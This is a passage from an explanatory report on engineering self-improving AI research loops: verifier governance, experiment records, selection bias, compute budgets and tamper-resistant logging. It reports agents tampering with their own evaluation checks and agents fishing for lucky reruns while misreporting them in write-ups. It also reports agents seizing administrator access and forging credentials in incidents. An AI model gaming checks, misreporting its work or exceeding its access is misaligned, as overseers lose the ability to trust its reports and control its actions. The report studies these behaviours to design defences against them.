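These rates are hard to interpret because one code change can contain many edits. If a change has ten harmless edits, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the test edits, which Sol wrote to resemble tampering. An edit can also meet the definition regardless of its intent or whether it raised the score. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code, although the researchers had kept the official evaluation fixed. Many were probably changes to the agents'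 checks on themselves.

The results on ancestry matter more for the design of a loop, because they show that the company should audit each candidate before it becomes a parent. By the end of the long runs, the best Hyperagents agent had inherited an average of 5.2 findings, and the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent 3.5. Some dated from the first ten iterations of a run of 80 or more. Luna's audit cost about 3% as much as Sol's, so the company could use a cheap model to audit every change and send what it flags to a stronger model or a person.

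### Changing the evaluator without giving up control

Freezing the evaluator makes it easier to protect but can limit how far the agent improves. Some work, such as writing scientific papers, has no benchmark, and existing benchmarks may saturate or become easy to game. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) therefore lets evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes this as making evaluation part of the self-improvement loop instead of keeping it fixed.

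In a coding experiment, an evolving code reviewer added a second score to the one from the benchmark's tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches were level at first, but the fixed-evaluator search then stopped improving. All the reported scores for both agents are whole multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may be small and the gap could be only a few tasks. In another experiment, the acceptance rate for machine-written papers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the reviewers were also models.

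Even this system restricts changes to its evaluator. It divides the search into periods and freezes the evaluator within each one. During each period, challengers compete on a held-out set of cases with trusted answers. At the end, the best challenger replaces the evaluator only if it beats the evaluator on those cases. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. The code that does the scoring and runs the search never changes.

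Measurement error limits how much protection this gives. If each evaluator's measured score is within η of its true score on the trusted cases, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the old one. With an η of 3 points, a replacement could lower the true score by up to 6 points. The set of trusted cases has to be large enough to keep η small.

Other systems keep a similar fixed core. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), the evaluator's instructions and skills can change during a task, but the permissions and acceptance rules can't. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews several systems whose evaluators change and finds that each still checks an improved evaluator against something external, such as a benchmark, a formal proof checker or human judgement.

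The invented company can follow this pattern with a separate, slower approval track for its verifier. Candidates for the coding agent go through the gates every week, while changes to the tests, the judge or the gates wait for a monthly review. An agent may propose such a change, but it can't label the runs used to test the change or approve the result. People run the old and new verifiers on the same labelled runs and compare their strength and rates of wrong approval. They also repeat the delete-the-signal test. If the new verifier passes, the company retests the current agent with it and stops comparing new scores with those from the old verifier.

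The drawback of the slower track is that the loop tests about 256 candidates between reviews, and any of them could exploit a flaw in the current verifier. If someone finds such a flaw before the next review, the company should halt promotions until the review takes place. A hurried repair would skip the checks that the slower track provides. The company also needs to retest every version that the flawed verifier approved, since later candidates may descend from those versions.

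## Recording every experiment and picking a winner honestly

Even an accurate verifier can mislead the company if nobody knows how many candidates it tested before one passed. To provide that number, the experiment database should record every test the loop starts, including the ones that crash.

### What a record holds

The candidate with the new tool for looking up functions, 7c1e in the registry, might have this record:

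```
EXPERIMENT 5120
hypothesis        a function lookup will help most in files of
                  over 2,000 lines (written before the test)
proposer          agent 5be1, run 8841
parent            a952
candidate         7c1e
code difference   one new tool, 84 lines
test              52d8   400 tasks, one attempt at each
random seeds      one per task, listed in the job file
outcome           finished; 6 attempts voided and repeated
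results           216 solved, parent 200; 26 gained, 10 lost;
                  verdict and transcript for every attempt
cost              $480, 190 machine-hours
related trials    2 drafts of the same tool: one crashed,
                  one stopped early
decision          sent to a confirmation test, by the gate service
```

The proposing agent has to write its hypothesis before the test starts, because an agent that explains results afterwards can find an explanation for almost any pattern. This hypothesis predicts where the gains will appear, so the 26 gained tasks can support or contradict it. Hypotheses also guide the search in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026). Its system, HypoExplore, designs neural networks for vision tasks and keeps a memory of each hypothesis to help choose the next uncertain idea to test.

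A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices. Seeds matter most in training experiments, where a different seed alone can change the finished model's score.

Failed and abandoned runs need records as complete as those of successful runs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which agents design and train new neural network architectures. It stops a training run if the model's prediction error is suspiciously low, if compiling takes too long, or if training is less than half as fast as the baseline. These rules save computing time, but a badly chosen rule would also remove good designs. An engineer can discover this only if the database lists each stopped run and the rule that stopped it. In one comparison, 37.4% of ASI-ARCH's 120 attempts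 produced a valid result, so a database of only successes would have left out most of them.

Machine-learning researchers first built such databases to share results. In *Experiment Databases* (2012), Joaquin Vanschoren and colleagues argued that published papers leave out details that others need in order to check or reuse an experiment, and proposed public databases to hold them. Vanschoren and others then built OpenML, a website where researchers upload their runs in a standard form. Each run links to the program that produced it and to a task, which fixes the dataset, the split between training and test data, and the scoring method. Anyone can therefore compare different researchers' runs on the same task.

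### Choosing the next experiment

In an improvement loop, the agents also use the database to decide what to try next. For example, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, maintains a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and a fixed piece of code runs and scores the new programs.

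If the search always altered the single best program, the population would soon fill with near-copies. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can use island models, in which several populations develop separately, or MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each kind, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

AlphaEvolve's population is a working set and doesn't record everything the system tried. According to the same paper, only top-ranked, correct programs go back into the database, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how the database drops some programs once it is full. This is sensible for choosing parents, but the remaining programs aren't enough to count the trials or study the failures. A company should keep a permanent record of every trial and compute the working set from it.

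ASI-ARCH logged 1,773 completed experiments on linear attention, a family of designs in which the computation needed to process a text grows in proportion to its length. It keeps a pool of the 50 highest-scoring architectures from this log. For each new experiment, an agent modifies one architecture from the top ten and receives four others, ranked 11 to 50, as examples. The pool stays frozen for the first 200 experiments, so that early lucky scores don't dominate the search, and is then updated after every 50 new results. Before training starts, the system also compares the agent's stated motivation with the five most similar ones in the log, and a model rejects the proposal if it is only a superficial variation.

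*ASI-Evolve* (2026) stores the motivation, program, results, analysis and running time of each experiment, and offers several rules for choosing which past experiments to show the agent. In its tests, the choice of rule strongly affected how long the search kept improving. One of the rules, UCB1, adds a bonus to options the system has rarely tried. In its standard form, it picks the option with the highest value of *x̄* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*), where *x̄* is the option's average score so far, *n* is how often the system has tried it, and *N* is the total number of trials. Suppose that after 100 trials, one option averages 0.60 over 50 trials and another averages 0.50 over ten. Their values are 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03 and 0.50 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the system tries the second option next.

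Some evidence suggests that past results help. Xu and colleagues had a model classify where the ideas in each architecture came from. It attributed 44.8% of the ideas in the 105 best architectures to earlier experiments, compared with 37.7% in the rest. However, the classification was a model's judgement, and agents later in the search had more results to draw on.

A stored result doesn't help if the agents never see it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected full records of 121 searches by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In a typical search, about 30% of the lines of code that agents added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the 121 searches. Some of the re-added lines may have been common ones that any program needs, but showing agents what their predecessors deleted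 would be easy to try.

Complete records also let researchers check whether the search was worth its cost. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and had an ordinary optimiser adjust only the numbers in them. With 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the search's final result in 13 of 15 cases. If a loop uses its last few hundred model calls to make such adjustments, an ordinary optimiser could probably achieve the same gains at a much lower cost.

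### Replaying and forking a run

A list of inputs and scores doesn't show how a run would have gone if one step had been different. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents that was designed to show this. It records everything an agent does as events in a log that programs can add to but never edit. Each event includes its type, contents, time and source, and usually the earlier event that triggered it. Applying all the events in order gives the agent's current state.

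To replay a run, ActiveGraph rebuilds the state from the log. A language model might answer differently the second time, so ActiveGraph stores each answer under a hash of the complete request and reuses it when the same request comes up. In strict mode, it also reruns the agent's own code, compares every new event with the recorded one and reports an error at the first difference.

ActiveGraph forks a run by copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing from there with something changed. If the change comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the company pays only for the steps from 150 onwards. A loop could use this to test a new prompt in the middle of a long repair job while keeping everything before that point the same.

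Nakajima suggests this use but built no self-improving agent and did not measure whether ActiveGraph improves performance on any task. The demonstration used recorded model answers to research three companies for an investor, and it logged 671 events. Replays take longer as the log grows, and a tool that sends an email still sends it during the original run. Changing a prompt in a fork means paying for new answers wherever that prompt is used.

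The database should label replays so that nobody counts one as a second trial. Each fork is one new trial, so a fair comparison needs several forks with the change and several without it.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much the outcome can vary from the same starting point. For each of 36 moments when a search had reached a new best score, they sent the model the same prompt ten more times. The typical replay never reproduced the original program and reached 76% of its score. Some shortfall was to be expected because the original programs had set records, and setting a record usually involves some luck.

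### The luckiest of 64 candidates

The same thing happens when the company picks the best of its weekly candidates. Suppose all 64 have the same true success rate as the current version, 50%. If each candidate gets its own random sample of 400 tasks, its score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of 64 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.34 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring candidate will therefore appear, on average, to have gained 2.34 × 2.5 = 5.85 points, or about 23 tasks, by luck alone.

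The invented company reduces the error by running every candidate on the same 400 tasks. If two equally good candidates get different results on 10% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.10/400), or 1.6 points. Each candidate contributes half of the variance, which is 1.1 points of standard error. The luckiest of the 64 candidates then leads by 2.34 × 1.1 = 2.6 points on average. This is less than half the earlier figure, but it could still hide another candidate's true gain of 2 points.

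Some candidates will really be better, but the winner's score still exaggerates its gain. Suppose the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.1²) = 1.5 points, and the best one averages 2.34 × 1.5 = 3.5 points. Only 1²/(1² + 1.1²) of that, or 45%, is real, so the company would announce a gain of 3.5 points when customers would get only 1.6.

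ASI-ARCH reduced this problem by testing in stages. Of its 1,773 small models, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the baseline design, and passed the first filter. The researchers retrained about 150 of these at 17 times the size, and 105 of them achieved the best results in that comparison. Five went on to a still larger training run. These five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 points on six new ones, where one of the five scored slightly below DeltaNet.

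Xu and colleagues take the second figure as confirmation that the gains don't come from overfitting to the search benchmarks. It suggests that part of the gain is real, but the gain shrank by more than half, as one would expect if the search had partly selected for luck or for quirks of the original benchmarks. Scores on the new benchmarks may also depend less on architecture, so the shrinkage doesn't cleanly measure selection bias.

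In the records that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, selection sometimes led the search toward worse solutions. On programming-contest problems, the searches selected programs by their public test scores, and the researchers later scored the programs on private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

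### Sizing a confirmation test

The remedy is to choose the winner with one set of tasks and measure its gain with another. Suppose the company wants to detect a true gain of 2 points with 80% power, meaning that the test passes such a candidate 80% of the time. It also uses a one-sided 5% level, meaning that a candidate no better than the current version passes at most 5% of the time. For a normal distribution, these two requirements correspond to 0.842 and 1.645 standard errors. If both versions attempt the same tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the number of tasks needed is:

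(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.10 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

If each version attempts a separate set, the variance of both scores counts in full:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 7,700 per version

The paired test takes 3,080 attempts, about 12% of the loop's weekly total of 25,600. The unpaired one takes about 15,400, or 60%.

Both figures assume that the tasks are unrelated, that they resemble customers' jobs, and that nobody has used them to develop or choose the candidate. They also assume that each task is attempted once and that only one candidate is tested. The 10% is a guess that the company should check against its own records. In experiment 5120, the results differed on 36 of 400 tasks, or 9%. If a candidate changes the agent's behaviour more, the results might differ on 20% of tasks, and the paired test would then need about 3,090 tasks.

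Most teams don't have 1,540 unused tasks. With the company's 100 held-out tasks, the same test could reliably detect only gains of about 8 points or more. Detecting a 4-point gain takes about 380 tasks, so the company could combine several promising edits into one candidate and confirm them together. It wouldn't know which edit had helped, but the test would be feasible.

A candidate that fails shouldn't simply get another try. A candidate that is no better than the current version has a 19% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests at the 5% level. Even with only one test a week, a year in which nothing improved would produce 2.6 false promotions on average (52 × 5%). The company should therefore retest the current version from time to time against one from several months ago.

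Random seeds cause much of the variation in training experiments, so confirming a result requires new runs with new seeds. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports on AI models that tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier, and scores each solution over 200 runs. Averaging over 200 runs makes the standard error about 14 times smaller than that of a single run. Training a large model 200 times would be too expensive, so large experiments usually have to use a few seeds and look for larger differences.

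### Who counts the trials

All of these calculations depend on knowing how many trials there were. Experiment 5120 showed a gain of 2.7 standard errors. The chance of luck producing a gain at least that large is about 0.35% in a single test, but about 20% for the best of 64 independent comparisons. The real figure for the 64 candidates would be somewhat lower than 20%, because they are all compared with the same test run of the parent. An agent that reports only its best run leads readers to the 0.35% figure when 20% is closer to the truth.

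Agents have already done this in a controlled test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asks agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they haven't seen. That unseen paper describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access.

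Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the gain that Epoch AI accepted was 15% of SDPO's. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Its claimed gain came from repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best, so Epoch AI excluded it. The best of ten runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above a method's true average, so even a useless method can appear to work.

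Both agents did this, and their transcripts show that both recognised it would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different runs or stages of training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely mentioned the existing methods behind them.

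InnovationEval has used only one paper as its standard so far, so the 15% is weak evidence about how well agents do research in general. The evidence of misreporting is stronger, because Epoch AI could compare the write-ups with the transcripts. It isn't clear whether the agents meant to deceive or were confused, but the database has to be reliable in either case.

Agents can also report their mistakes openly. In a 12-week experiment that ended in November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that agents commonly withdrew mistaken claims in public and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with human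 ones. They gave the agents 9.32 out of 10 for how well the claims matched the evidence, and the humans 7.23. But agents in the experiment often overstated null results when reviewers saw only the text, and running the code and data revealed flaws that text review had missed. A high score from a model that reads the paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper reports every trial.

Honest reporting also takes skill. The AI company Prime Intellect had models search for faster ways to train a small language model, and found that the models differed greatly in how they interpreted noisy results. An agent that mistakes a lucky run for a discovery may leave out the other runs because it sees them as failed attempts at the same thing.

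The infrastructure should therefore count the experiments. The scheduler gives each job an experiment number and opens its record before assigning it a machine. If the job never reports back, the scheduler marks the record as abandoned. These records don't show when an agent trains one model and then tests 20 checkpoints of it within the same job, so the scoring service also has to log every request for a score. When an agent writes up its work, a program fills in the number of runs and scores from these logs and lists all the results.

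People still have to decide which trials belong together. An agent could rename its hypothesis after each failure and report every attempt as the first. To avoid relying on the agent's labels, the company can count every score on the same test since the last promotion, whatever the hypothesis. That count may be too strict for a candidate unrelated to the others, but the confirmation test gives it a fair chance.

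An engineer can check the log against the computing bill. If the provider charged for 3,000 GPU-hours and the experiment records add up to 2,100, the other 900 hours went to idle machines or to trials that nobody recorded. The engineer should find out which before the company promotes anything from that batch.

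## Allocating compute to experiments

Experiment 5120 cost $480 for 400 task attempts, or $1.20 each. At $480 per candidate, the invented company pays about $30,700 a week to test all 64 candidates in full, and most of that is spent on candidates that are no better than the current version. The scheduler can reduce this cost because it decides which experiments start, how large each one is and when it stops. Someone also has to decide who may raise a budget.

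Some jobs should take priority over others. *A Reference Architecture for Datacenter Scheduling* (2018) reports that Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, lends idle capacity to low-priority jobs and stops them when a more important one needs it. An improvement loop can treat speculative experiments this way and put a fix for a fault in the live version first. The scheduler must then void any attempt it interrupts, or candidates tested in a busy week will look worse than those tested in a quiet one.

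The scheduler also shouldn't rely on the amount of resources requested for a job. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) reports that users overestimate the resources they need in more than 90% of cases, and that this can waste up to 98% of the resources requested. For training experiments, the measured use of similar past jobs is a better guide. For benchmark attempts, the test manifest fixes the memory, so the scheduler can only vary the number of tasks.

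### Successive halving

Successive halving gives every candidate a small test, drops the weakest, and spends the savings on larger tests of the rest. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied it to the tuning of machine-learning models in 2016. Despite the name, many versions keep fewer than half. Here the company keeps a quarter each time:

| Round | Candidates | Tasks each | Task runs | Cost |
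|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 25 | 1,600 | $1,920 |
| 2 | 16 | 100 | 1,600 | $1,920 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | $1,920 |
| Total | | | 4,800 | $5,760 |

Full testing takes 25,600 runs, so this saves 81% of them, but it loses some good candidates, mostly in the first round. With 25 tasks, a candidate with a true solve rate of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/25), or 10 points. Suppose 63 candidates match the current version's true rate of 50% and one has a true rate of 60%. The top quarter begins about 0.67 standard errors above the average, at a score of 56.7%. The better candidate has a standard error of 9.8 points, so it reaches that cutoff only about 63% of the time. In the other 37% of weeks, the company discards its best candidate without knowing it.

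Later rounds are more reliable. If luck in one round doesn't carry over to the next, the better candidate wins all three rounds about 56% of the time, compared with about 94% under full testing. Testing in rounds can still be worthwhile, since fully testing one batch takes as much compute as testing five batches of 64 in rounds, but that depends on whether the agents can write 320 candidates a week as good as the original 64. If good ideas are scarce, the company should use more compute in the first round. Using 50 tasks in that round raises the total to 6,400 runs and the better candidate's chance of surviving the first cut to about 77%.

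Giving all 64 candidates the same 25 tasks improves selection without extra compute. If equally good candidates get different results on 10% of tasks, as before, and the better one differs from them on 20%, the better candidate's chance of surviving the first cut rises from 63% to roughly 80%.

If each candidate is tested on a separate sample of 25 tasks, one that is truly 2 points better survives the first cut 32% of the time, only slightly more often than the 25% for one with no gain. A test this short can find broken candidates and large improvements but not much else. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its first ten tasks in roughly this way. Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes a similar "evaluation cascade", in which a new program moves on to harder tests only if it did well enough on the earlier ones. With a fixed pass mark like this, compute use can vary from week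 to week, whereas successive halving always promotes 16 candidates, even if the whole batch is poor.

The experiment database has to store the number of tasks attempted with every score. A candidate that solved 18 of 25 tasks before the scheduler dropped it has a score of 72%, and an agent looking for a parent could rank it above one that solved 240 of 400, or 60%.

### Small models and large ones

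Training a small model can give a precise result that does not hold for a large one, and repeating the small run will not show what happens at the larger size. A test on 25 tasks, by contrast, is noisy but measures the right thing, so more tasks will fix it.

Changes that help a small model may not help a large one. A change may help a small model make better use of its limited capacity, which a large model needs less. The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, often differs between sizes, so a rate tuned on the small model can handicap the large one. Some kinds of instability also appear only in large or long runs.

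A scale ladder tests the same change at several sizes and looks at the trend. Suppose the company plans to train a model with 6.4 billion parameters and has two proposed changes to the training code. The gains below are invented, in benchmark points over an unchanged model of the same size:

| Model size | Share of the full run's compute | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 0.02% | +3.0 | +0.5 |
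| 400 million | 0.4% | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 6% | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 6.4 billion | 100% | about 0, if the trend holds | about +1.7, if the trend holds |

Anyone who tested only the smallest model would choose A. The trend across the ladder favours B. However, a straight line through three points is a rough guide, and each point needs enough seeds to show that the trend isn't noise.

The smaller runs take little compute because training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data. If both grow fourfold, compute grows sixteenfold. Together, one run at each of the three smaller sizes takes about 6.7% of the compute for the full run, so testing A, B and the unchanged model takes 20%. The unchanged model needs its learning rate tuned as carefully as the others at every size. If an agent tunes only the model with its own change, the improvement it measures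 will include the benefit of tuning.

### How agents handle a budget

A scheduler could give the agent a sum of money and leave these decisions to it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach. The team, led from Princeton University, took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether changing a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

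Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU allowance, and it could check at any time what remained. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. They also settled on a direction too early. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some basic positive results. The other ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly with small or artificial tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done.

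The researchers had tried to prevent this with a rule that an agent couldn't start writing for 48 hours, but the rule didn't work. A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The sixth day was also the researchers' decision, made after both agents had handed in drafts that their own automated reviewers rated "Weak Reject".

Running experiments in a poor order can waste work. One agent spent days building up a paper on personality traits before it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. A scheduler could require such a comparison before allocating compute to any larger follow-up.

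A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in the opposite way. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it the tabular-data question in OpenAI's own harness, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to test hypotheses and began to scale up a solution only when a few hundred dollars remained. A spending cap wouldn't have helped either kind of agent much, but releasing the money in stages and reserving a fixed share for the final experiments might have helped Sol.

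Better budgeting probably wouldn't have rescued the papers, though. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented GPU machines that kept crashing. The study covered only two questions, the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have since come out. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement, which could have influenced the study.

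People also differ in how much they spend on agents. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference, the computation that runs finished models, at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, excluding the cost of any training experiments the agents start. Fortune (2026) attributes the gap to a few people who are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. The heavy users may not get ten times as much done, and OpenAI cautions that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as such measures suggest.

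Spending varies too much between users for one daily limit per person to work. A $1,000 limit would stop the heaviest users before midday, and a $7,000 limit would let a typical user's faulty script spend more than ten times that user's normal amount. A limit per experiment avoids both problems.

### Improving the scheduler itself

The scheduler is also software, so an agent can propose changes to it. Google has used one such change since about 2024. Borg has to fit jobs onto machines that have limited processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. Google DeepMind had AlphaEvolve improve the function that ranks the machines available for each job. The result fits in a few lines:

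score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the function favours machines on which the job would take the same share of both free resources.

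For example, a job might need 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 8 cores and 10 GB free, so *c* is 0.25, *m* is 0.8 and the score is −4.56. The job goes to the first machine. It would have left the second with 6 free cores but only 2 GB of free memory.

AlphaEvolve developed the function in a simulator, using past snapshots of Google's workloads. Engineers then tested it on recent data that the search hadn't seen and released it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which is a lot of machines for one small function. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the function had been in production for over a year. The 0.7% figure is Google's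 own and has no error range.

The white paper explains that Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly because the code performed better. The other reasons were that engineers could read it, debug it, predict what it would do and deploy it easily. These advantages mattered because a fault in Borg can affect everything Google runs, but they weren't strictly necessary. *LAVA* (2024) describes a learned model that helps Borg place virtual machines. Engineers built the model into the scheduler's program and released it by canary first. A careful release can partly make up for a model being harder to review than readable code.

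The change was also safe because the function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad version could waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it. The invented company can copy this design by letting agents propose how to order the queue, while keeping quotas and permissions in code that the agents can't edit.

It can also copy the simulator. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes Google's "digital twin" of Borg, which recreates real clusters from saved files and runs a scheduling algorithm on them. One fully tested week is enough for the company to start. Engineers take the 25,600 stored results, assume the scheduler had only 25 per candidate, and count how often each cutting rule would have dropped the eventual winner. This takes almost no compute and replaces the assumptions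 behind the 63% with the company's own data.

### Limits outside the agent's reach

A compute budget, like write permissions, needs to be enforced from outside the agent. The services that allocate machines and model calls should refuse further work when the budget is exhausted or the accounting service is unavailable. Subagents draw on the same balance as the agent. The agent may read that balance and request more, but a person or a fixed rule must determine the outcome, and no subagent can approve the request.

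An agent that runs jobs in parallel can overspend if the accounting service only checks its balance before each job starts. Suppose the agent has $500 left and submits four $480 experiments at the same moment. All four pass the check, and the agent spends $1,920. The service therefore has to set aside the full $480 before each job starts and return whatever the job doesn't use.

Every charge should be linked to a registered job. The scheduler already creates a record for each job before assigning it a machine, so it can link the keys the job uses for machines and model calls to that record. Operators can then trace a runaway cost to the experiment that caused it.

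The company also has to reserve compute for checking. The confirmation test from the previous section takes 3,080 attempts, and retesting the current version, testing the verifier and running the monitors also take compute. If these jobs share a queue with the candidates, they will wait longest when the loop is busiest, which is when the company most needs them. Borg can set resources aside for future jobs in blocks called "allocs", as *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* explains. Low-priority experiments can use the reserved machines when they would otherwise be idle, as long as the scheduler can take the machines back immediately.

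Limiting one kind of work may only shift compute to other work. In August 2026, when OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure environments, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. That is fine if the concern is one model. But if the invented company finds a security flaw in its sandbox and wants to run fewer candidates until the flaw is fixed, it has to lower the total quota, or the scheduler will fill the free machines with other experiments.

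## Telemetry: watching the loop and stopping it

Lowering a quota keeps new experiments from starting but doesn't affect those already running. The company also has to be able to see what each running job is doing and stop it without relying on the job's own code.

### What to record

| Level | What to record | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Every step, with its reasoning, tool call and result | Why a file disappeared |
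| Training | Prediction error, reward, speed and flagged behaviour at each step | When a bad habit began |
| Machines and network | Processes, logins, use of keys, attempted connections | What the code really contacted |
| Customer use | Version, errors, cost, whether the customer kept the repair | Whether a higher test score helped anyone |

Agent traces are the most useful telemetry for finding ordinary faults. OpenAI (2025) wrote that its customer-support operation uses step-level traces to replay its agents' runs and inspect their tool calls. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from the developers' intentions) across reinforcement learning steps, and using them to help decide whether to continue a run. Machine-level records can show that a candidate did not cause a problem. The cloud company CoreWeave offers a tool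 that identifies which graphics processor is slowing down a large training job, a slowdown that an engineer might otherwise blame on the candidate's code.

These records usually start out in different places. Snowflake, a data-platform company, explains that one program often logs a model's inputs while another logs its outputs elsewhere, so engineers have to build their own keys to match them, and timeouts leave some records without a partner. The scheduler already gives each job an identifier, so the remedy is to attach it to every record. For one task in experiment 5120, the joined records might look like this:

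```
JOB 5120-173    candidate 7c1e    task 173
14:02:07  agent     step 12: plans to install a missing library
14:02:08  tool      starts the package installer
14:02:09  network   package store: allowed
14:02:11  network   unknown outside address: refused
14:02:12  system    installer exits with an error
14:02:15  agent     step 13: notes that the library is unavailable
```

The agent's account is true but omits the refused connection. A script inside the package may have tried to make the connection, or the agent may have arranged it. An engineer who read only the transcript would have no reason to ask about it.

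The infrastructure has to attach the identifier, because an agent that labelled its own records could omit the identifier or use another job's. A network log can take the identifier from the sandbox, since each sandbox runs only one job. Each subagent needs its own identifier and its parent's. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, already works this way. The machines' clocks must also agree, because a four-second error in this example would make the refused connection appear to come before the installer started.

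### Logs that agents can't rewrite

During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Administrators can usually delete the logs on machines they control, so those machines should send their logs elsewhere within seconds. Axios adds that on the same day, in a separate test, another model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. After a break-in like this, engineers have to replace every key the agents touched, and they need intact logs to identify those keys.

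Write-once storage accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them before a set date. In one mode of Amazon's S3 storage service, even the account owner can't move that date earlier. The storage should belong to a separate account that no agent or training job can log in to. CoreWeave sells part of this arrangement, a relay that streams CoreWeave's audit and access logs to a customer's security system and buffers them to make delivery reliable.

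A hash chain makes tampering visible on any kind of storage. Each record includes the hash of the previous one:

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* followed by record *i*)

If someone alters record 500, its hash and every later hash change. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the company copies the latest hash to another system every minute.

Monitoring also needs a way to detect records that never arrive. If the records are numbered consecutively, a jump from 812 to 815 shows that two are missing. Each sandbox can also send a short signal every ten seconds, and the scheduler can halt any job whose signal stops.

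Permanent logs also preserve customers' code and any passwords an agent printed. The company can encrypt each customer's records with a different key and destroy the key when the customer asks for deletion.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

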